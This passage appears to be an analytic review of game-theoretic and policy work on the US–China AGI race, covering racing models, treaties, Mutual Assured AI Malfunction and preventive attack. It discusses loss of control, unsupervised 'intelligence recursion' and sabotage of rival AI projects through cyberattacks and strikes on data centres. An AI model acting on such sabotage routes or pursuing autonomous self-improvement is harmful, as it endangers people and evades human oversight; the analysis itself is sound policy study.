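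The gain from defecting is also larger for a frightened state. If a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is secretly racing, and that holding back would then leave it 60 worse off than racing too, its expected gain from defecting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25, so an expected loss of 16.2 no longer deters it. Threats are therefore least effective against a state that is racing out of fear, and more frightening threats may increase that fear.

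### Racing as the punishment

A state can also punish a defector by joining the race, which is a much more credible threat than nuclear war. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes this kind of punishment in its model.

They start with a single choice. Two equally capable countries each develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them gets there first and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller but still positive benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration costs both countries *c*, which covers risks such as misuse and loss of control. Accelerating alone pays when

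(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 16. With *c* = 10, a country gets 60 from mutual restraint and 66 from accelerating alone, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 20, it gets 56 from accelerating alone, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases, because a country whose rival accelerates bears *c* whatever it does.

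Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. For simplicity, assume that neither country's income before AGI depends on its pace, and that *c* = 10. Holding back is worth 60. Accelerating is worth 66 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, accelerating is worth 50, because the other country will then accelerate too. Neither country gains by accelerating first as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 per cent.

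A round is in effect the time it takes a country to notice that its rival has accelerated and to match its pace. If AGI is years away, a state that defects gains little before the other side responds. But if an intelligence explosion could decide the race in weeks, the punishment may come too late, so restraint is hardest to maintain when it matters most. This fits Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout.

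The threat to race passes Selten's test of subgame perfection, because a country whose rival is accelerating does better by accelerating too. But the punishment is weak if the defector expected a race anyway. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the risks the same way and that the loser of the race still benefits. A government that expected its rival to subjugate it would have to replace *B* with a large negative number.

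*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a harsher contest between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the fastest economic growth, but in the one-round game each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

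Repetition therefore has opposite effects in the two models. This can happen because a state that expects to face the same rival next year has a reason to keep cooperating with it, but also a reason to weaken it now. Root finds that cooperation on preventing the spread of AGI becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

### When a state might pause alone

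*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, each of two states either races or pauses. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both sides, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If a state that paused wins, there is no such risk.

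They compare the harm of a catastrophe with the value of a safe victory. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. Their formulas then imply that both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

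Pausing alone can make sense because it reduces the shared risk. In this example, the state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and would do so safely. But a state under a real moratorium would have stopped trying to build superintelligence. The pause Roussel and colleagues describe is closer to a slow and perfectly safe development programme, so the result supports a unilateral ban less than it may seem to.

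In their model, a leader and a follower may also behave differently. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader pauses regardless of what the follower does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this case subversion. A threat of retaliation would then have to deter the follower, which may also be the more frightened state.

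Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about AI has grown. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls and the government safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about how governments will act. The United States and China sped up their AI programmes during the same years.

### How a shared catastrophe can fail to deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a preemption game to explain why warnings might have no effect on the race. In this game, "preemption" means deploying AGI before a rival does, and no one attacks.

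Tan compares the choice with a nuclear first strike. A strike costs *I* to mount and has a chance *p* of disarming the rival. If it works, the attacker gains *V*. If it fails, the attacker suffers retaliation costing *D*. A state that does not strike keeps the peace and gets 0. Striking therefore pays only if *V* is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

With *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than about 122 if *p* = 0.9, and more than 1,020 if *p* = 0.5. As in ordinary nuclear deterrence, the attacker needs more to gain when the retaliation would be worse or the strike is less reliable.

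In the AGI race, *p* is the chance that AGI is safe when a state deploys it, and *D* is the harm to each side if it isn't. The first state to deploy gets the whole prize. Tan assumes that if a state waits, its rival deploys with the same chance of disaster. The expected harm, (1 − *p*)*D*, is then the same whether the state deploys or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. Deploying is better than waiting whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*.

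Suppose *p* = 0.8, *V* = 100, and *I* and *D* are as before. A state that deploys expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130. A state that waits expects −200, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. So it deploys, even though it would much prefer that no state did. It would do the same for any prize worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5.

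Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the race more foolish but doesn't slow it down. Tan also expects that a limited AI disaster would do little to stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. A shorter version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that mutual assured destruction becomes "merely a baseline condition" of the game.

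### Whether the shared risk really cancels

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Abraham and colleagues' model has the same cancellation, but only when the other country is already accelerating. Tan says their model is about the decision to start a race, whereas his is about what happens once the race is under way.

Suppose instead that there is a chance *h* that the rival will hold back if the state does. Waiting then reduces the shared risk, and deploying pays only if *V* is greater than

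(*I* + *h*(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

The threshold is 12.5, as in Tan, if *h* is 0, and 262.5 if *h* is 1. With a prize of 100, the state waits if it thinks its rival is more than 35 per cent likely to hold back. So the size of the catastrophe does matter to a state that thinks its rival might hold back.

Waiting can also help if the rival uses the extra time to work on safety. Suppose the rival no longer feels rushed, works on safety for another year and raises its chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent. The state that waits then expects to lose 100 instead of 200, which is less than the 130 it would lose by deploying.

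The same reasoning can also speed up the race. Tan points out that a state which thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to deploy first. If it puts the rival's chance of success at only 70 per cent, it expects to lose 300 by waiting. It would then deploy to stop the rival from deploying, even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Each side could believe this about the other, and the side that most feared a catastrophe would then be the most eager to deploy first.

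If retaliation falls only on the defector, it adds to the expected loss from deploying but not to the loss from waiting. If the chance of retaliation is 16.2 per cent, as before, and the defector would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, the expected loss from deploying rises by 162, from 130 to 292. The expected loss from waiting is still 200, so the state waits.

But a nuclear war would probably hurt both sides. If the state expects its rival to defect, and expects to fight the same war when that happens, it also loses the 162 by waiting. The loss from waiting is then 362, so the state deploys. Nuclear war has become another shared catastrophe, and the threat of it doesn't affect the state's choice because it adds the same loss to both options.

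The threat of retaliation still helps if the rival might hold back. With the threat, the state waits if it thinks its rival is at least 19 per cent likely to hold back, compared with 35 per cent without it. Deterrence can therefore support restraint between states that already trust each other a little, and each state's restraint is more believable if its rival knows that the state fears retaliation.

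Better monitoring could build that trust. Tan expects a state that can see its rival is years behind to take its time over safety. But monitoring near the end of the race may lead a state to rush out its own unsafe system if it sees that its rival is about to succeed.

### Enforcing an agreement by force

Some people who want an international ban on superintelligence would back it with military force. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a breach of the ban more than a war between nations.

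Bombing a nuclear power to stop its AI project makes sense if one is nearly sure, as Yudkowsky is, that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that put the chance at 5 per cent would find the bombing much harder to justify. The country being bombed might also believe its project was safe and see the airstrike as an unprovoked attack.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead it. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly fewer than many recent models needed, and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

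Most of the draft concerns detection. Countries would share intelligence and could ask for inspections of suspicious sites, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. They would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers, working on a different approach to AI, would be much harder to find.

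A country that broke the treaty could face closer monitoring, the loss of its chips or sanctions. The treaty's council could also recommend "Protective Actions" to stop the project, with airstrikes as a last resort.

These penalties would work best against smaller countries. Bombing a data centre does less harm than a nuclear war, but a state is much more likely to do it to a country that cannot hit back. With *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9 as before, if the enforcers are 80 per cent likely to carry out a strike that does 30 units of harm, the expected harm is about 13 units, nearly as much as the 16.2 from a nuclear threat that few people believe.

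Between the United States and China, the treaty would depend on the same doubtful threats as before. The two countries would be the council's first members, and inspections would need its unanimous agreement, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own verification effort.

The agreement also leaves the chips intact so that people can go on using today's AI. A state that expelled the inspectors would therefore still have its data centres. Destroying the chips would give the other side longer to respond to a breach. Scher and colleagues considered this, but did not think the benefit clearly outweighed the drawbacks.

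Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence and cooperation to racing, partly because mutual threats slow both sides down while a race speeds them up. They accept that deterrence could lead to military escalation. Deterrence would be especially dangerous if AI made computers and laboratories so secure that a rival could no longer sabotage them before the race was won, leaving missiles as the only threat.

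### Sharing the winner's gains

A state also has less reason to defect if it can count on a share of what the winner gets. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *c* = 10. If the winner makes a modest transfer of 20 to the loser, the payoffs become 80 and 40, and the advantage from accelerating alone falls from 16 to 8. That is less than *c*, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

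In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally capable states can sustain a mutual pause once catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, if the loser gets nothing. If the loser instead keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe victory, that threshold falls to about 0.8.

Tan's model requires much more. Tan proposes a treaty version of a windfall clause, a commitment to share the profits of a breakthrough in AI. With *p* = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of the prize for a state to delay deployment until it was worth the risk for both sides combined. If the prize were split equally, neither side would gain by being first.

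The commitment problem also affects promises to share. If the winner promises 49 per cent but the other side thinks there is only an even chance that it will keep its word, the promise is worth about 24 per cent. In this model, such a promise does almost nothing to slow the race, because a state would deploy for any prize above about 24, when it should wait for one worth more than 512.

If the two countries agreed to share before either had won, they would avoid some of this doubt. Each could own part of the leading AI companies, or they could run a joint laboratory whose systems neither could use alone. But a share of the money would not reassure a government that feared conquest. It would want a share of control, which a state that expects to win has little reason to offer.

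Sharing may help on balance even though it makes the loser less willing to retaliate. Suppose it cuts the gain from defecting from 10 to 6, and the chance that the victim is willing to retaliate from 30 to 20 per cent. The defector's expected loss then falls from 16.2 to 10.8, which is still well above the gain of 6.

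## Sabotage instead of war: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over an AI project, but they could more easily believe a threat to break into the project's computers, because carrying it out would be much less dangerous for the country that made it. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, described a system of deterrence based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

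### The proposal

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it.
2. States can see such a project coming, because it needs enormous data centres and AI companies guard their secrets badly.
3. States can disable the project at a cost they would accept.
4. Every state knows that its rivals would do this, so none dares to bid for dominance.

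The project they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help.

Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on its rival. It could then secretly interfere with the training of a model, and move on to overt cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI are at the top of the ladder. Starting low gives the rival a chance to stop. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that starting low also lets the attacker find out which methods work and show that it is serious.

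Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers will drift into this situation anyway, and they want governments to make it safer. Rivals would discuss in advance which kinds of AI work would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities, and let each other check what the data centres were doing. They would also avoid fortifying the data centres heavily, which would leave them open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their missile defences.

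### Acting before the harm

Under MAIM, a state attacks while its rival is still building the dangerous system, so that the system never works, instead of waiting to retaliate after an attack as it would under mutual assured destruction. This is mainly deterrence by denial, and it avoids the problem of the empty threat. In the earlier example, the victim lost 20 by submitting and 100 by retaliating. Suppose it could instead sabotage the project before completion, losing 5 in the attempt, with a 60 per cent chance of success. Its average loss would be 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 13, which is less than 20. A state that cared only about itself would therefore carry out the threat, even without spite or a desire for revenge.

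The drawback is that the state has to act on a forecast. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, however, attacking on a forecast is preventive. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He thinks peace lasted because neither superpower could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a standing policy.

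In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will very probably survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and everyone understands all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think AI sabotage lacks some of these features and may lack the rest.

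Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. They are right about retaliation, and their case on attribution may be stronger than they claim. A saboteur that nobody can identify has little to fear, so its threat to act is more believable. But if sabotage is anonymous, a third country could attack an American project and let China take the blame, and Washington might mistake an ordinary fire in a data centre for an attack.

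### Would governments see a threat to their survival?

A state has little reason to sabotage a rival that is only slightly ahead. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, that it could probably steal an American model, and that its nuclear forces might survive whatever the Americans built. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. If a leader three months ahead sped up its research tenfold, it would make as much progress in those three months as it used to make in 30.

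Mazarr doubts there will be such a leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to be strong in some fields long before others. On this view, no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate the rest. He adds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect such a moment, though this could change if a clear threshold appeared. Erica Lonergan, writing for Perry World House, cites the MAIM proposal as an example of the hype about military AI.

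The first rungs of the escalation ladder may not require governments to believe in superintelligence. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies spy on rival technology and prepare cyberattacks as part of their ordinary work. But a president would need to be convinced before approving a missile strike on another nuclear power. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. One of his reasons for doubt is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could miss the danger until it was too late to act.

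A government would also have to justify the attack. Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in a 2025 essay. Hendrycks and Khoja say this better describes a rival's bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp the stakes, as it did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. For now, most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and would consider it an outrage to bomb a data centre. Unless that changes before a crisis, the first state to attack will look like the aggressor.

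### Can a state tell how close its rival is?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough for it to work. Satellites and trade records can help a state estimate how many chips and data centres its rival has. They reveal much less about new algorithms, which may matter just as much. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

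American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or they might miss a new kind of model altogether. Arnold also points out that there are many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are building advanced models. Suppose Chinese intelligence had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly deciding that a given laboratory was close to superintelligence. With 12 laboratories and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46 per cent.

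Spying could make the rivalry worse, since a spy who can see how far a laboratory has got can usually steal its methods too. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress or spread false reports of it. If each side also thinks the other may attack on suspicion, each may decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotage gives governments that misread the evidence a specific way to act on their mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can only get them by making a threat that its rival believes. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see,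 such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, though this would look much more like blackmail.

An assessment of the AI company Anthropic shows how hard it is to judge progress even from inside a laboratory. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per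 cent of the speed-up, but were unsure of that too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought publishing it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

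According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August had already said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

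A foreign intelligence agency would not be invited in, as METR was, but it would have far more people and might steal what Anthropic redacted. It would also be looking for a bigger change than a twofold speed-up, since research done without people would visibly change how a laboratory worked. Still, the METR assessment is evidence against the idea that states can see a bid for superintelligence coming in time. An outsider could learn from it that Anthropic was speeding up, but not whether a recursion was months or years away.

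### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja name a red line past which sabotage would be justified. A state would cross it by setting a huge fleet of AIs to engineer the next generation of AI entirely on their own. *Refining MAIM* objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react, because the process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years, leaving time to act.

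Even a slow recursion may have no obvious beginning, because a company can hand over research to AI one task at a time. This fits METR's finding that AI was already responsible for much of Anthropic's speed-up while people were still doing research there. A laboratory may also approach the line without meaning to, because a model trained to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can keep improving a model after training ends.

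Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no country has yet shut down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what a pilot would have to do to be shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never fire.

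These examples show that a vague threat can work when the threatened state has little need to go near the line. Russia can keep its aircraft at home, and most governments have no pressing reason to black out American cities. But AI companies make money by automating more work, including their own research, so competition continually pushes them towards the line.

*Refining MAIM* would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. The same institute later published a draft treaty that takes this approach. Other countries can see a chip factory being built, and construction takes years, so a threat of sabotage would be easier to time. The threat would also be harder to justify, because the computers would not yet be doing anything dangerous. States would also have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

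### Could sabotage stop a project?

AI projects are currently easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. Only a few suppliers can make the best chips and the machines that produce them, so a powerful state could block deliveries for months or years.

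Sabotage can damage an AI project without stopping it. If intruders spoil a training run, its developers can restart from the last good copy. An attack on the hardware has to destroy a large share of it to cause a long delay. The best-known attack of this kind is Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010. According to *Refining MAIM*, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of the chips in a 90-day training run, the run would take about 101 days. To delay it by six months, the attacker would have to destroy two-thirds of the chips and keep the developer from replacing them.

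Missiles could do more damage, but Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, since a few data centres might matter most if one project were far ahead. However, a recursion would consist largely of many copies of a model working in parallel, and those copies could run in separate buildings.

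The war with Iran offers some evidence of how well data centres withstand attack. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Customers in the region lost service, and the company advised them to move their work to data centres elsewhere. Fairly cheap weapons can therefore put a large commercial data centre out of action, though a company with sites in other countries can shift much of the work. Iran was already at war, so the strikes are little evidence of whether a state at peace would do the same.

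Stealing a rival's model has much the same effect as sabotaging it, according to one reply to Wildeford and Delaney, because theft closes the gap between the two countries. Theft would be less useful to a country with too few chips to run the stolen model. Delaney suggests that China could also tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to trust the model with military work, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from.

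Sabotage will probably become harder. Wildeford and Delaney mention that AI projects could use underground sites and spread training across many locations. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such defences would take much time and effort and make the project less competitive, which is part of what the saboteur wants. This is a good answer for the near future, but it implies that a state that plans to rely on sabotage should not wait too long.

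### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

A state deciding whether to bid for superintelligence has to compare what it would gain by succeeding with what it would lose if others stopped it. Let *G* be the gain, *K* the loss, both compared with holding back, and *m* the chance that sabotage stops the project. The threat deters the state when

*m* > *G* / (*G* + *K*).

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that *K* would be very small, because a state loses its programme whether it holds back or is sabotaged, and so might as well go ahead. Suppose *G* = 100 and *K* = 10, for the money wasted. To deter the state, sabotage would then have to be at least 91 per cent likely to succeed. None of the evidence about sabotage supports a figure that high.

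Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is to forbid only the most dangerous work. A state that gave up automated AI research could keep the rest of its AI industry, which sabotage might otherwise badly damage. If that raised *K* to 50, a 67 per cent chance of success would be enough. Attacks on targets outside AI could raise *K* to 1,000, so that a 9 per cent chance would be enough. But *Refining MAIM* points out that such attacks are deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of escalation. They also bring back the difficulty of making a threat that a sensible government would carry out.

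The threat of retaliation is weakest against a state that is losing the race. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that such a state would welcome an exchange of attacks. Suppose the state that is behind has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and an exchange that wrecked both countries' data centres would give each an even chance. It would gain from being hit if it could hit back, so the leader could not deter it by threatening to respond in kind. This depends on how quickly each side could rebuild. China might end up worse off if American export controls prevented it from replacing its chips.

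The leading state may also hope to reach superintelligence before a rival sabotages its project. Mazarr notes that it could then use the superintelligence to block an attack, so the threat of sabotage gives it another reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Sabotage would slow it down and force it to spend money on defence. If it fortified its laboratories and rejected every offer to talk, other states would know that its intentions were hostile. The last point is doubtful, because a state that only wanted to keep out thieves would fortify its laboratories too.

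Both sides might sabotage each other's AI projects and continue their own. Abecassis reports that this often happened in tabletop exercises, where people play the two governments. The players slowed each other's projects, but he had not seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development. Root also derives mutual sabotage as the outcome of a single round of play between the United States and China. A few games are weak evidence, but this result is to be expected if each attack takes little effort and achieves little.

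The risk of war accumulates over a series of small attacks. Suppose a state is prepared to climb up to four steps of the escalation ladder, and each step has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. Overall, the state has about a 70 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 12 per cent chance of war. In practice, the later steps would be riskier than the earlier ones. Wildeford and Delaney add that the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack might deter China from taking the first step.

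Delaney tries to estimate how likely the whole argument is to hold. Besides the 70 per cent chance that China would see a threat to its power, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, but the calculation shows why someone can find each step plausible and still expect MAIM to fail.

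### A temporary brake

Even if MAIM worked, it would probably not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the hardware an advanced project needs. Eventually a state could build a dangerous system without a large data centre to watch or attack. They still give MAIM qualified support, because a delay would give researchers more time to work on controlling AI and governments more time to prepare. They would consider it most seriously if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close.

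Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have two main reservations about this kind of deterrence. First, the threat works without an attack only if leaders on both sides already believe that the other fears superintelligence enough to act. If one government doesn't understand this, it will continue its AI development and the other will have to attack. Second, a long standoff might lead each country to build AI systems designed to defeat the other side, and such systems could be more inclined to seek power. They cannot say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

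### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would make restraint its formal doctrine, be more open about its plans, and avoid using new AI capabilities to bully others. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing and defending its data centres, strengthening its power grid and other essential services, and preparing the public for attacks that use AI.

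He admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. The commitment problem also applies here, because a state could keep its promise for years and break it when its rival seemed about to succeed. Resilience works by denial, so it does not depend on trust.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, proposes a related plan inspired by the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards instead of firing at the first warning. The strategy calls for making American AI harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to leave later leaders as many choices as possible, not to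 win the AI race or slow it down.

Mazarr's plan and the Rideout strategy both call for the protection of data centres that states would forgo under MAIM. If superintelligence arrives gradually, protection seems the better policy, since it discourages attacks and no rival is about to become all-powerful. If a recursion could give one country a decisive advantage within months, well-protected data centres would frighten its rivals, because they could no longer stop it without going to war. Neither plan would much help a state that finds its rival already pulling far ahead.

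Delaney shows how the choice also depends on what people fear most. Someone who thinks researchers will not learn to control superintelligence without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, and will want data centres to be remote and not too secure. Someone who fears nuclear war more, or who would rather see the United States win than share the future with China, will want data centres to be fortified. Both have reason to support research on verification, since any agreement to slow down would need a way to catch cheats without spies or sabotage.

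## Whether leaders would order a preventive attack

Every threat in the AI race, from sabotage to nuclear war, depends on a leader who would order the attack. Burdette and Demelash, writing for RAND, try to work out when a leader would do so. They ask what governments would do if AI kept advancing quickly towards AGI, without forecasting whether it will.

### What a leader would have to believe

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their framework of four variables: how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Conflict here includes a peace in which the stronger rival makes intolerable demands. In the formula for deterrence, the shift in power and the expected conflict determine the benefit of stopping the rival (*B*), and the other two determine the chance of success and the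 attacker's losses.

Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of a preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, both arriving quickly and lasting. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

They analysed three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their description of a leader who might "roll the iron dice" suggests why, since such a leader holds all three of these beliefs: that a rival's AGI would permanently shift power and leave the country at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying it, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting will not grow into a general war that would destroy the country anyway.

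Few leaders are likely to believe all of this at once. Suppose a government is 40 per cent likely to expect a large and lasting shift in power, 50 per cent likely to think its rival would abuse that power, 30 per cent likely to think an attack would work, and 30 per cent likely to think it could contain the fighting. If these beliefs were independent, the chance that it held all four would be under 2 per cent. They probably aren't independent, because a government frightened enough by one may persuade itself of the rest. If a government that expected the shift was 60 per cent likely to hold each of the other three beliefs, the chance that it held all four would be about 9 per cent.

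Other RAND researchers give further reasons to expect restraint. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, points out that wars between states have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years, even though states and leaders have always had enemies. He expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, because everyone can see how much harm they would do. Limited attacks are harder to deter and can still grow into wars.

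### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of their study, applies the finding to preventive attacks as well as wars.

This is surprising, because the state that is losing the race seems to have more to fear. It might end up under a rival's control, whereas a state with a monopoly on AGI would lose only its advantage if the rival caught up. But a state that already has AGI is better placed to attack. It knows from experience what AGI can do, while its rival has to rely on a forecast. It may also be able to use AGI to find targets, break into networks and defend itself, which its rival can't yet do.

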